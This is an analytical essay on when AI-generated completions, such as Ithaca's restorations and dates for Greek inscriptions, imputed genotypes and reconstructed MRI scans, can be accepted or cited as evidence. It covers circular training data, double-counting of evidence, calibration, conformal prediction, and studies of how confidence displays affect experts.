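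An invented example shows why this can matter even if every editor is careful. Suppose that 100 decrees once had either "alliance" or "assembly" at the same point. The word survives in 40 of them, and it is "alliance" in 24 and "assembly" in 16. The editors of the other 60 each choose "alliance" because it is the best single guess. The collection now has "alliance" 84 times and "assembly" 16 times. A model trained on it would learn that "alliance" appears there 84% of the time, although it appears in only 60% of the decrees where the word survives. Hard calls in genetics, which record only the most likely genotype, distort counts in the same way.

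The circularity objection to Ithaca generalises from cases like this:

1. Editors restore lost words from parallels, so their restorations favour common wording.
2. Ithaca learned from restored and surviving words alike, so it favours the same wording.
3. It will therefore tend to agree with editors even where they are wrong.
4. Agreement between Ithaca and an edition is then weak evidence of what the mason carved.
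5. If editors adopt Ithaca's suggestions, these will enter later training collections, and later models will tend to agree with them too.

The size of the effect is unknown. Nobody seems to have trained the same model with and without the restorations, which would be the simplest way to measure it.

Assael and colleagues report that Ithaca made 45 mistakes and Pythia made 74 in restoring the 378 missing letters of IG II² 116, the Athenian alliance decree, when scored against the edition by Rhodes and Osborne. If each mistake is one letter, Ithaca differed from the editors in about 12% of the letters, compared with an error rate of 26% on hidden letters in the main test. Wherever Ithaca differed from the edition, the editors' wording was still among its top 20 suggestions, whereas in the main test the right answer was missing from the list about 22% of the time.

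Ithaca matched editors' restorations of lost letters more often than it matched the surviving letters on stones. This could be because Ithaca shares the editors' habits, or because the text was easier to restore. Athenian decrees are full of formulas, and the main test gave long gaps as much weight as short ones. The comparison can't separate these causes. The 45 mistakes should be described as 45 disagreements with Rhodes and Osborne, since nobody knows whether Ithaca or the editors were wrong.

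Assael and colleagues anticipated the objection that training on conjectures is circular. They reply that it would be circular only if Ithaca were presented as giving a single, objectively true answer, whereas it offers suggestions of the same kind as the conjectures it was trained on. On this view, Ithaca speeds up the reasoning from parallels that epigraphers already do.

This is a fair defence of showing a list to a specialist. Someone who sees "alliance" above "assembly" and "proxenia", each with a probability, knows that the first is a guess. But the reply does not address the invented example, where every conjecture is reasonable and the collection is still misleading, or the way the paper scores the 378 letters. The paper defines "history from square brackets" as taking a proposed restoration for ground truth, and then uses Rhodes and Osborne's restorations "as ground truths".

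Another experiment by Assael and colleagues counts against the strongest form of the objection, that such a model can only repeat what scholars already believe. They removed from the training data a group of Athenian decrees with the old sigma, which the database dates by the traditional rule. Ithaca then dated these decrees to about 421 BC on average. Its estimates were about 5 years from the newer dates that historians have proposed, while the database's dates were about 27 years away. Ithaca had evidently used something in the wording that the old rule had overridden. This is encouraging for dates, which historians can check against outside evidence such as the laser scan, but such evidence seldom exists for a lost word.

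### From a model's list into an edition

The reply also depends on readers continuing to recognize a suggestion as a suggestion. Once an editor prints one in square brackets, readers can see that someone supplied the word, but not whether a scholar or a model proposed it. Vatin's illustration lost its caveat at a similar step, even though he had stated it in print and his successor was a leading specialist.

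Nobody seems to have documented a case in which a standard edition or database printed a model's restoration as part of its text. The nearest example is "to do as", which Apollo Restore proposed for PHerc. 1667 and McGovern and colleagues endorsed. They say that a model proposed it, so a future editor who adopts the words can credit the source. If the editor doesn't, the words will look like any other conjecture.

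The lack of recorded cases is weak reassurance, because an epigrapher who finds a word on Ithaca's list and then finds a parallel for it can honestly publish the restoration citing only the parallel. A later search of editions would not reveal how many restorations began this way. Ithaca has been freely available since 2022, and new editions can take years to appear and longer to reach the databases, so any effect on the databases is probably still small.

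The team that read PHerc. 1667 deliberately ran a similar loop, retraining its ink model on the model's own output. The team knew which labels came from the model, and a person checked them before each new round. If restorations suggested by models pass through editions and databases into new training data, each round could take years and involve people who have never met. No one would be responsible for checking the labels, and no one could remove the model's contributions later unless editors had recorded them.

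## When a completion may be accepted

One historian prints "king" in brackets in a text from Philippi, another assumes the word so that a translation reads smoothly, and a third cites it as evidence that cities already used the title. Each use of this seven-letter restoration needs a different justification.

### Believing, accepting and citing

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance in a 1992 book. In his account, belief is involuntary and comes in degrees, while acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing. An epigrapher whose evidence makes "alliance" 46% likely cannot decide to be 90% sure of it. *Mind and Supermind* quotes Cohen's definition of acceptance as "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" something, which means using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context. An editor can therefore accept "alliance" for an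 edition while only half believing it.

Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one setting and not in another, and that such acceptance is more than pretending. A translator who has to fill the gap can accept "king", but should leave it out when writing a history of Macedonian royal titles.

Cohen also holds that people who accept several premises are committed to whatever they see follows from them, whereas people who believe the premises are not. Long arguments from restorations are therefore risky. Suppose a conclusion depends on three restored words, each 80% likely to be right, and errors in them are independent. A historian who accepts all three words must accept the conclusion, although the chance that all three are right is about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

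A completion cited as evidence must meet a higher standard than one that is only accepted, because it must also make some further claim more probable.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a historian's theory has a probability of 0.5, and a certain word would appear on a stone with probability 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.1 if it is false. In 100 such cases, we would expect the theory to be true in 50, and 45 of those stones to have the word. We would expect the theory to be false in the other 50, and 5 of those stones to have the word. If the word survives, the historian's stone is one of the 50 that have it, and the theory is true for 45 of those. Seeing the word therefore raises the theory's probability from 0.5 to 0.9.

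Now suppose the word is lost and the historian infers it. Fifty of the 100 stones had the word, so its probability is 0.5. The theory has a probability of 0.9 if the word was there and 0.1 if it was not:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The theory stays where it was. This holds for any numbers, because the calculation only sorts the 100 cases into two groups and puts them back together. With T for the theory and W for the word, the general rule is:

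P(T) = P(T | W) × P(W) + P(T | not W) × P(not W)

A historian who treats the inferred word as if it had survived will give the theory a probability of 0.9. That makes the word seem more probable too, at 0.82, which appears to confirm the restoration. Counting the word as evidence again would raise the theory's probability to almost 0.99, although nobody has learned anything new about the stone.

Surviving traces change the result in proportion to how well they distinguish the word from the alternatives. A trace listed as "2 to 1" in the table is twice as likely to appear if the word stood there as if it did not.

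| What survives | Probability of the word | Probability of the theory |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| a trace of 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| a trace of 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| a trace of 100 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| the whole word, beyond doubt | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A model's suggestion can still teach a historian something if it draws on texts the historian did not know. Those texts are then the evidence, and they count only once. Hammond supported restoring "king" at Philippi partly by citing two stones on which the title survives. A historian who then lists Philippi as a third piece of evidence for the title counts those two stones twice.

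### Independent support

The calculation suggests that a completion should be accepted only if something other than the prior that produced it supports it. This support can come from a surviving stroke, a joined fragment, a direct measurement or any check that could have counted against the completion. Running Ithaca again is not such a check, and agreement from another model trained on the same editions is a weak one.

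Taken strictly, this condition would forbid many restorations that nobody doubts. If the last two letters of a formula are missing and the formula survives complete on a hundred similar stones, an editor needs no trace of those letters to restore them. The prior alone justifies believing the restoration and printing the letters in brackets. Independent support becomes essential when someone uses the completion as evidence for a claim that helped to produce it.

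Evidence can also be more or less independent of a conjecture. As Youtie described, a papyrologist who knows the proposed word may see its letters in a faint trace, so the conjecture can partly shape even a reading of the original. A transcription made before the reader heard the conjecture is better support, though that reader has expectations too.

### Live alternatives

Badian argued against "king" because other words could fill the gap. This suggests a second condition, that the evidence should rule out the plausible alternatives. An obvious objection is that a clever scholar can always think of another wording, so no restoration would ever meet this condition.

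An alternative is live only if it fits the traces, is probable enough to count and would change the conclusion. A historian of royal titles can't ignore the choice between "king" and "jointly", but one who needs only the fact that Philippi sent envoys to Alexander can, because the envoys went either way.

Alternatives that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with because no one can exclude them one by one, but tests show how often a model's suggestions leave out the right answer. When Assael and colleagues hid letters that survive, Ithaca's list of twenty suggestions lacked the right answer about 22% of the time. A historian who has good reasons to reject nineteen of the twenty should therefore not conclude that the last one is right.

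In medical imaging, many images fit the same measurements, so radiologists need to know whether the realistic ones agree. If a lesion appears in all of them, its presence does not depend on which one the program returned.

### The cost of being wrong

Rudner (1953) reasons in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. He argues that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

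A simple formula expresses this. Let C be the cost of accepting a wrong completion and M the cost of failing to accept a right one. Accepting is the better choice when

p > C ÷ (C + M)

where p is the probability that the completion is right. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly accepting is nine times as bad, it is 90%. "Alliance", at 46%, fails both.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objected that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept them, and leave the decision to whoever acts on them. One hypothesis can serve many uses, and an error is more serious in some than in others. A given probability that a polio vaccine is free of active virus might be high enough for inoculating pet monkeys but too low for children, and the scientist cannot tell from the hypothesis which use is intended.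 An editor who restores words faces the same problem, since the editor cannot foresee every argument that will draw on the edition.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability. Jeffrey denied that assigning a probability amounts to accepting anything. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives the more practical answer that scientists risk error long before they state a conclusion.

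Her main example is a study of rats given dioxin, which toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists have evaluated the same slides of liver tissue at least three times, with different results. In 1990 seven of them, assembled at the request of the paper industry, could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities and decided by majority vote. Their verdict led the state of Maine to relax its dioxin regulation. The more borderline growths a pathologist calls cancerous, the more dangerous dioxin looks. Hiding from the pathologists which rats had received which dose would not have fully solved the problem, because the higher doses left visible signs of poisoning in the liver.

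A letter dotted as uncertain and a faint shadow on a scan call for similar judgements, so the probability that reaches a later user already reflects someone's choices. Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities still works well wherever a record can include them. Geneticists follow it when they use expected allele counts instead of hard genotype calls. It works badly for an MRI reconstruction, which normally comes as one finished image. Someone has to choose what that image shows, and the consequences of error properly bear on that choice.

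Scholars might abuse this condition by lowering the threshold for restorations they like. Douglas's distinction between two roles for values rules this out. Values may help decide which errors are worth risking, but they cannot count as support for the claim itself. A historian's attachment to a theory is not evidence for a word, and it does not make leaving the word out a worse error.

### Whether all evidence is partly inferred

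The strongest opposing view is that completions deserve no special suspicion because observations are inferences too. Rudner quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that reports of observation and the most abstract theories differ "only in degree and not in kind". A papyrologist needs years of training to see a letter in a few strokes. Even an MRI image made from a full set of measurements is calculated. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues that machine learning, like any other way of generalising from cases, must start from conceptual or theoretical assumptions.

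Scientists also use completions productively. The AI program AlphaFold generates predictions of protein structures that nobody has tested by experiment, yet *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) argues that it produces scientific knowledge. On this view, a completion that is 95% likely to be right is as good as a reading that is equally likely to be right.

That is correct if the question is which word stood on the stone, but the two can differ completely as evidence for a theory. Suppose no trace of a word survives, and a model or an editor is nearly sure of it from expectation alone. The word may be probable whether or not the theory is true, in which case it could not support the theory even if it had survived. Or it may be probable because the theory is probable, in which case it adds no support beyond what the theory already has. With the figures above, the word can be 80% probable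 without any trace only if the theory is already 87.5% probable.

This reply doesn't need a sharp line between observing and inferring. The table of traces runs smoothly from no trace to a whole word, which fits Quine's continuum. A completion is suspect when its place on that scale is hidden and readers mistake a trace of 1 to 1 for one of 100 to 1.

### Relying on what one cannot check

Even a careful scholar can't check most of what they accept. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that relying on others in this way is rational. If a layperson has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, the layperson is justified in believing it, even without understanding the expert's reasons. Someone who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Hardwig extends this argument to scientists and scholars, who depend on one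 another's work.

He adds two limits that matter for completions. Learning that an expert has evidence gives the layperson a reason to believe a claim, but it does not strengthen the case for it. And a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence.

In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) doubts that the argument extends to models. On this account, scientists who depend on one another need a strong form of trust, which they can place only in someone who can be held responsible. They can accept an opaque instrument if some trustworthy person understands it and answers for it. Nobody fully understands how a large neural network reaches its results, so no one can answer for it in this way. *Of Opaque Oracles*, a reply to Koskinen, offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample and argues that relying on an opaque system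 does not require such trust.

The reply seems right about models that have tested well. Developers can answer for how they tested a model even if they cannot explain a particular output, and a scholar can reasonably rely on a tested success rate for similar cases. Opacity is still a drawback. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that it can undermine doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high, even though medical AI systems are often very accurate.

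For a lost word, however, the model's opacity is a secondary problem. Hardwig's chain has to end with someone who has the evidence, and no one in it has seen the missing letters. If an editor defers to Ithaca and a historian defers to the editor, both are relying on parallels from other inscriptions, and they would be even if the model were perfectly transparent. A reading of a sealed papyrus has better support because it rests on a scan of the ink itself.

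### A scroll, a variant and a lesion

The easiest case is PHerc. Paris. 4, where the letters that contestants read in 2023 with an ink model match deposits that people can see in a better scan. The scan could have contradicted the model, so it independently supports the readings. For the letters it covers, it also rules out the main alternative, that the model produced letters that are not there. Historians can cite these letters as readings, but the check does not extend to every word that papyrologists supply between them.

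An imputed variant in a disease study can be acceptable evidence even though no one measured it. The reference panel does not record which of the study's participants are ill, so the prior used to fill in the variant does not already contain the conclusion. If the program has no information about the variant, it gives patients and healthy people the same expected count, and no link appears. Errors that affect both groups equally therefore tend to hide real links. Imputation errors can create false links if the groups differ in ancestry or if laboratories measured them with different chips, so researchers have to rule out those explanations.

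Researchers can accept an imputed variant as a reason to study a region of the genome further, as they did with the rare variant in the pancreatic cancer study, but they should not tell a participant that they carry it.

A lesion that appears only in a reconstructed scan fails the first two conditions. Agreement with the raw data doesn't show that the lesion is real, because an image without it may fit them equally well, and the program may have drawn it from other patients' scans. A second scan is still reasonable, because missing a real lesion would do far more harm than scanning again unnecessarily. Suppose, using invented figures, that an unnecessary repeat scan does 1 unit of harm and a missed lesion does 50. The formula gives a threshold of 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%, so even a doubtful lesion justifies a second scan. Now suppose an unnecessary operation does 30 units of harm and waiting a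 few days for that scan does 1. The threshold for operating at once is 30 ÷ 31, or about 97%. The radiologist should therefore accept the lesion as a reason to scan again, but not as a diagnosis.

### The Athenian decrees

Ithaca's dating of the disputed Athenian decrees to about 421 BC is the hardest of the four cases. The traditional sigma rule dates them no later than 446/5. The decrees show Athens managing its empire, so moving them from the 440s to the 420s changes the history of how Athenian rule developed. When Assael and colleagues held the decrees out of the training data, Ithaca dated none of them earlier than 433. Assael and colleagues single out two of the decrees.

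| Decree | Date by the sigma rule | Newer proposal | Ithaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalcis swears allegiance to Athens | 446/5 BC | 424/3 BC | 420 BC |
| Kleinias's decree on collecting tribute | 448/7 BC | 425/4 BC | 424 BC |

"Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks" states that Ithaca's dates for these decrees "independently align" with recent scholarship. This is plainly true in one sense, because the database had the old dates for them, so Ithaca could not have copied the new ones from it. Ithaca also uses only the wording of a text, not letter shapes such as that of the sigma. If other texts in the collection were dated early because of the sigma rule, they would have pulled its estimates away from the new dates.

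Removing a group of decrees labelled earlier than 446/5 may itself have pulled the predicted dates later. Decrees became more frequent in Athens during the fifth century, as the technology site Verdict notes in its account of Ithaca's training data, so early examples were already scarce. A model with few of them to learn from might date almost any decree about the empire to the 420s.

The strength of the result as evidence depends on the size of this effect. Suppose Ithaca correctly dates decrees from the 420s nine times in ten. If it also assigns decrees from the 440s to the 420s six times in ten, a late date from Ithaca raises an even chance that a decree is late only to 60%. If it makes that error one time in ten, the chance rises to 90%. Assael and colleagues do not report this error rate. They could measure it by holding out decrees securely dated to the 440s in the same way and checking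 how Ithaca dates them. Across all the test inscriptions, Ithaca's median distance from the accepted date range was 3 years, but the average was 29, about as large as the shift in dispute. Until the error rate is known, several late dates in a row are weaker evidence than they look, since the same bias would affect them all.

Assael and colleagues also concede that Ithaca is "no more or less circular in its reasoning than any other scholar", because it learned from dates scholars had assigned. By Hardwig's reasoning, another scholar's agreement strengthens a case only if that scholar brings evidence the others lacked. Ithaca adds some such evidence, since no historian could compare the wording of so many dated texts. But the historians who proposed the later dates had read many of the same inscriptions, so part of the agreement comes from shared material.

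A historian can reasonably accept the 420s as a working date for these decrees. The laser scan of the Egesta decree had already shown that the sigma rule can fail, and although one exception does not date the other decrees, Ithaca adds some support. Citing the dates as evidence about the empire is riskier. Scholars had doubted the early dates partly because they clashed with ancient writers' accounts of Athenian policy. A historian who now uses the later dates to show that those accounts were right about when Athens tightened its control is counting the accounts twice. Dates based on the decrees' wording alone would avoid this, but only if the scholars who dated Ithaca's other training texts had not relied on the same accounts.

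## Whether stated confidence can be believed

A threshold for accepting restorations is only as reliable as the model's stated probabilities. An editor who prints every restoration that a model rates at 90% expects one mistake in ten. If the model is right on only 70% of them, the editor will print three times as many mistakes as expected.

### Checking confidence against results

A *reliability table* shows calibration. Researchers take completions for which they know the right answers, sort them into bands by the model's stated confidence, and count how many in each band were right. In this invented example, a model has restored 200 gaps.

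| Stated confidence | Gaps | Average confidence | Right | Share right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 50% | 80 | 30% | 24 | 30% | 0 points |
| 50–80% | 60 | 65% | 33 | 55% | 10 points |
| above 80% | 60 | 90% | 42 | 70% | 20 points |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) averages the differences, giving each band a weight according to its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |share right in band b − average confidence in band b|

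Here n_b is the number of gaps in band b and N is the total, so the example gives

(80 ÷ 200) × 0 + (60 ÷ 200) × 0.10 + (60 ÷ 200) × 0.20 = 0.09

On average, the stated confidence differs from the actual success rate by 9 percentage points. In the highest confidence band, where an editor is most likely to accept a suggestion without looking further, the gap is 20 points.

A low ECE does not make a confidence figure useful. This model got 99 of the 200 gaps right. If it had given the same answers and stated 49.5% confidence for each, its ECE would be zero, but the editor could not use the figure to tell good restorations from bad. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found nearly constant confidence when three models rated their own diagnoses of skin photographs. Their average confidence on 318 cases was between 4.1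 and 4.2 out of five. It hardly changed with how difficult dermatologists found the case, and it didn't match how often the dermatologists agreed with the models. A clinic that referred only low-confidence cases to a doctor would miss many that dermatologists were unsure about.

### Tests on data that were never lost

Researchers can compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy only if they know the answers, so in these fields they mainly test models on letters, scan measurements or genotypes that they have hidden themselves. A model that is calibrated on hidden data stays calibrated on real losses only if those losses resemble the hidden data.

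Suppose a model states 80% confidence on each of 100 hidden gaps and fills 80 correctly. Of the 100 gaps, 70 are in stock formulas, where it gets 66 right, and 30 are in names, where it gets 14 right. Its calibration looks perfect overall, although it gets less than half of the names right. If names make up half of the real gaps that it rates at 80%, the same model will get about 70% of those gaps right.

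The gaps that historians use Ithaca to restore are probably harder than the hidden letters in its test. Editors restore the easy gaps themselves, so the gaps still open in the database behind Ithaca are mostly those that epigraphers could not restore.

Damage is not random, because a stone breaks where it is weak or exposed. A broken edge removes the ends of many neighbouring lines at once, including words that would have helped to restore one another. Assael and colleagues tried to prepare Ithaca for varied damage by hiding letters, training it on random sections of each text and deleting words with a probability of 20%, but they chose the places at random.

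Real gaps can also be longer than the test gaps, which had one to ten letters. About 17% of the gaps in the database are longer, and they contain a disproportionate share of the missing letters. About a third of the gaps in Ithaca's training distribution exceed ten letters, but the published accuracy scores do not cover gaps of that length.

Similar problems affect scans and genomes. Complete scans come from patients who could lie still, but short scans are especially useful for patients who can't. Granstedt and colleagues note that even a large collection of scans may lack rare abnormalities, so a model can pass its tests even if they don't include the lesion that matters most. Geneticists who test a method by thinning a genome have to start with a well-preserved one, but the method is meant for poorly preserved bones.

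### Design choices behind the number

Developers can change a model's stated confidence without changing how often it is right, for example through *label smoothing*. Normally, they train a model towards a probability of 100% for the right answer and zero for the others. With 10% smoothing, they lower the target to 90% and spread the remaining 10% evenly over all the options, including the right one. Ithaca chooses among 84 regions for an inscription's origin, so the target is about 90.1% for the right region and about 0.1% for each of the others. The confidence of a model trained this way tends not to go far above 90%, even on cases it always gets right.

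Assael and colleagues used 10% smoothing to keep Ithaca from fitting its training texts too closely and "to provide historians with a smoother distribution of predicted hypotheses". They do not make clear whether they applied it to restoring text as well as to attributing texts to regions. If they did, it would lower stated confidence more for longer gaps, because the probability of a word is the product of the probabilities of its letters. If no letter gets more than about 90%, an obvious two-letter restoration gets 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and an obvious six-letter one gets 53% (0.9⁶). An epigrapher could therefore see 53% beside a suggestion that is nearly always right. Smoothing may also reduce overconfidence on hard gaps. A reliability table for whole restorations would show whether stated confidence is too low or too high overall, but Assael and colleagues do not seem to have published one.

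A short list can instead make the stated confidence too high. Ithaca's list lacked the right answer for about 22% of hidden gaps. If a program rescaled the probabilities on such a list to add up to 100%, a word shown at 70% would have only about a 55% chance of being right (0.70 × 0.78).

### Recalibration, ensembles and uncertainty maps

Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, as *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes. The simplest remedy is to recalibrate the probabilities afterwards. In *temperature scaling*, researchers raise every probability to the power 1 ÷ T and rescale the results to add up to one. With T = 2, probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% become 59%, 26% and 15%. Researchers choose the T that best fits a set of cases with known answers. If one T corrects the errors at every level of confidence, the new probabilities will match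 success rates, on average, in cases like the ones used to choose T. Temperature scaling cannot change the order of the candidates or add a missing one.

Another approach is to train several versions of a model, called an *ensemble*, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This has no formal guarantee, because models trained on the same editions or scans can all make the same mistake. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) tested ensembles on four medical datasets. On the colorectal cancer dataset, the correlation between an ensemble's uncertainty and its error averaged −0.26, so the ensembles tended to be more certain where they were more wrong. The result varied widely between runs, and the paper compared ensembles with its own method.

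One method makes a network rebuild the patient's data from a compressed summary and treats a poor match as a sign of an unfamiliar case. It also divides the uncertainty among the inputs. For one man whom the model wrongly flagged for lung cancer, the entry "smoker: yes" contributed 0.48 of a total uncertainty of 0.92. An oncologist commented that the doctors needed to know how much he smoked. An expert can respond to such a warning by collecting the missing evidence. However, the method assumes that the model errs mainly on cases unlike those in its training data.

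An *uncertainty map* gives a range of plausible values for every pixel in a reconstructed scan. In *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026), a second network estimates these ranges from the reconstructed image, so the radiologist does not need a full scan for comparison. In the examples shown, the areas of high uncertainty overlapped the true lesions. But because the second network relies on that image, its ranges are unreliable if the network that reconstructed the scan is confidently wrong, and a sharply drawn false vessel could come with a narrow range.

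### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns rough estimates of uncertainty like these into ranges with a guarantee. *CUTE-MRI* (2025) applies the common "split" version to quantities measured from fast scans. Suppose a hospital wants a range for the width of a lesion that contains the true width 90% of the time. The procedure, with invented numbers, is:

1. Take 99 scans whose true answers are known and which the model did not train on.
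2. For each scan, divide the model's error by the spread that the model reported.
3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 2.5.
4. For a new scan, go 2.5 spreads either side of the prediction. If the model predicts 12 mm with a spread of 1 mm, the range is 9.5 to 14.5 mm.

If the new scan comes from the same pool as the other 99, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds however poor the model is, though a poor model will usually get wide ranges. *CUTE-MRI* uses the width of the range to decide when to stop scanning, so an uncertain image leads to more measurements of the patient.

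The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption can fail at a new hospital, for a child's brain after calibration on adults, or for a lost passage after calibration on hidden letters.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over all patients. Suppose the ranges are right 92% of the time for the 95 patients in 100 with common conditions, but only 52% of the time for the five with a rare disease. The overall rate is still 90%. A guarantee averaged over pixels is even weaker. If 90% of the pixels in a 320 by 320 image fall within their ranges, 10,240 do not, more than enough to cover a whole lesion.

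Three ranges for the same patient that are each right 90% of the time may all be right together only 70% of the time. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) describes ranges that cover several quantities at once. The guarantee for these ranges is also an average over possible sets of calibration scans, so the researchers checked it over 10,000 random trials. A hospital with a single calibration set could do somewhat better or worse.

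When the answer is a category or a word, conformal prediction gives a set instead of a range. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) uses the example of a diagnosis narrowed to diseases B and D with 95% confidence. Higher confidence requires a larger set. No selection from Ithaca's twenty suggestions could reach 90% on gaps like those in its test, because the list omits the right answer too often. A set with a 90% guarantee would often have to include "something else".

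### Whether showing confidence helps

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 experiments that people followed a model more often when it displayed high rather than low confidence, but did not make better decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that this was because people also struggled with the cases on which the model had low confidence. Epigraphers may face the same difficulty, since rare names are hard for both them and Ithaca.

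Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how misleading confidence labels affect people's use of AI advice. They gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice from a simulated AI labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was right on half of the puzzles. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when right advice had high confidence and wrong advice had low confidence, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. The reversed labels made people more likely to adopt wrong advice and much more likely to reject right advice.

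Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind of advice calibrated, but a well-calibrated model that states 90% confidence is still wrong one time in ten. Their labels for that advice perfectly separated right from wrong, which no real model can do, so most displays can be expected to achieve less than 20 points. They expressed confidence in words because people disagree about what the numbers mean. Earlier researchers had counted 75% as high confidence in one study and as medium in another.

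The best recent trial with specialists is *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), in which 30 pharmacists checked whether photographed pills matched a prescription. Each made 100 checks with AI help and 100 without. When the AI helped, half the pharmacists saw only whether the pill's features matched, and the other half also saw a histogram of 50 probabilities from the model. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 98% to 79% so that the pharmacists would see enough errors. The figures show how often the pharmacists decided correctly.

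| Pill and AI advice | AI-assisted checks per person | No AI | Advice only | Advice and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pill, AI rejects it | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pill, AI approves it | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pill, AI approves it | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pill, AI rejects it | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All checks | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

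Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists from advice to approve a wrong pill. But that conclusion rests on two checks by each of 15 people, and the difference was 25 right decisions out of 30 against 23 (83.3% against 76.7%). The evidence that the histogram made people doubt good advice about correct pills is firmer, because it comes from 240 decisions in each group. Overall accuracy was also slightly lower with the histogram than with advice alone. The trade may still be worth making in a pharmacy, where an unnecessary second check does less harm than giving a patient the wrong drug.

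Few other trials with clinicians isolate the effect of displaying an AI's confidence. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each and found only two that tested it. In one, seeing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but performance fell when the AI displayed high certainty, possibly because clinicians deferred to the AI. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends confidence scores to counter overreliance and calls for a long-term study of their effect on pathologists' training.

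Showing experts how uncertain a prediction is does not always stop them from accepting a wrong one. Wang and colleagues showed uncertainty scores to five medical experts, who still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Adding a breakdown of the uncertainty by input helped, but the group was tiny.

A stated probability can also change what specialists recommend without changing how they classify a case. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists who saw wrong estimates of cancer risk changed the recommended treatment or follow-up to fit the estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of a program that recognises genetic syndromes from faces, the researchers suspect that the probabilities displayed beside wrong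 predictions misled some users.

A persuasive explanation can have the same effect as a high confidence score. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a study in which ten readers assessed 100 chest cases with help from language models. Better-written rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions and more likely to accept wrong ones. In one case the model named the wrong tumour and gave a convincing rationale, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

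The most encouraging result came from a warning that the advising model did not produce. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six written cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not show which of the two cues helped. Other models may also catch planted errors more easily than errors they would make themselves.

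Since people often give AI predictions too little weight, some researchers have tried overstating the AI's confidence. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which this improved people's accuracy. At the weight of 0.26 that Agarwal and colleagues estimated for radiologists, the screen might have to show about 3,000 to 1 (8 raised to the power 1 ÷ 0.26) for a prediction worth 8 to 1 to have its full effect. That figure would badly mislead anyone who took it at face value, including people who later found it in a record.

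Accurate displays of uncertainty can also be hard to use. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a conformal set is not well defined. A set containing "alliance" and "assembly" with a 90% guarantee does not show how the 90% is divided between them, so an editor who accepts only readings above 50% cannot tell whether "alliance" qualifies. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), experts who plan nurses' shifts felt less confident in their decisions when a forecast showed its uncertainty. Their confidence was not significantly related to their performance, so the drop did not by itself indicate better or worse judgement.

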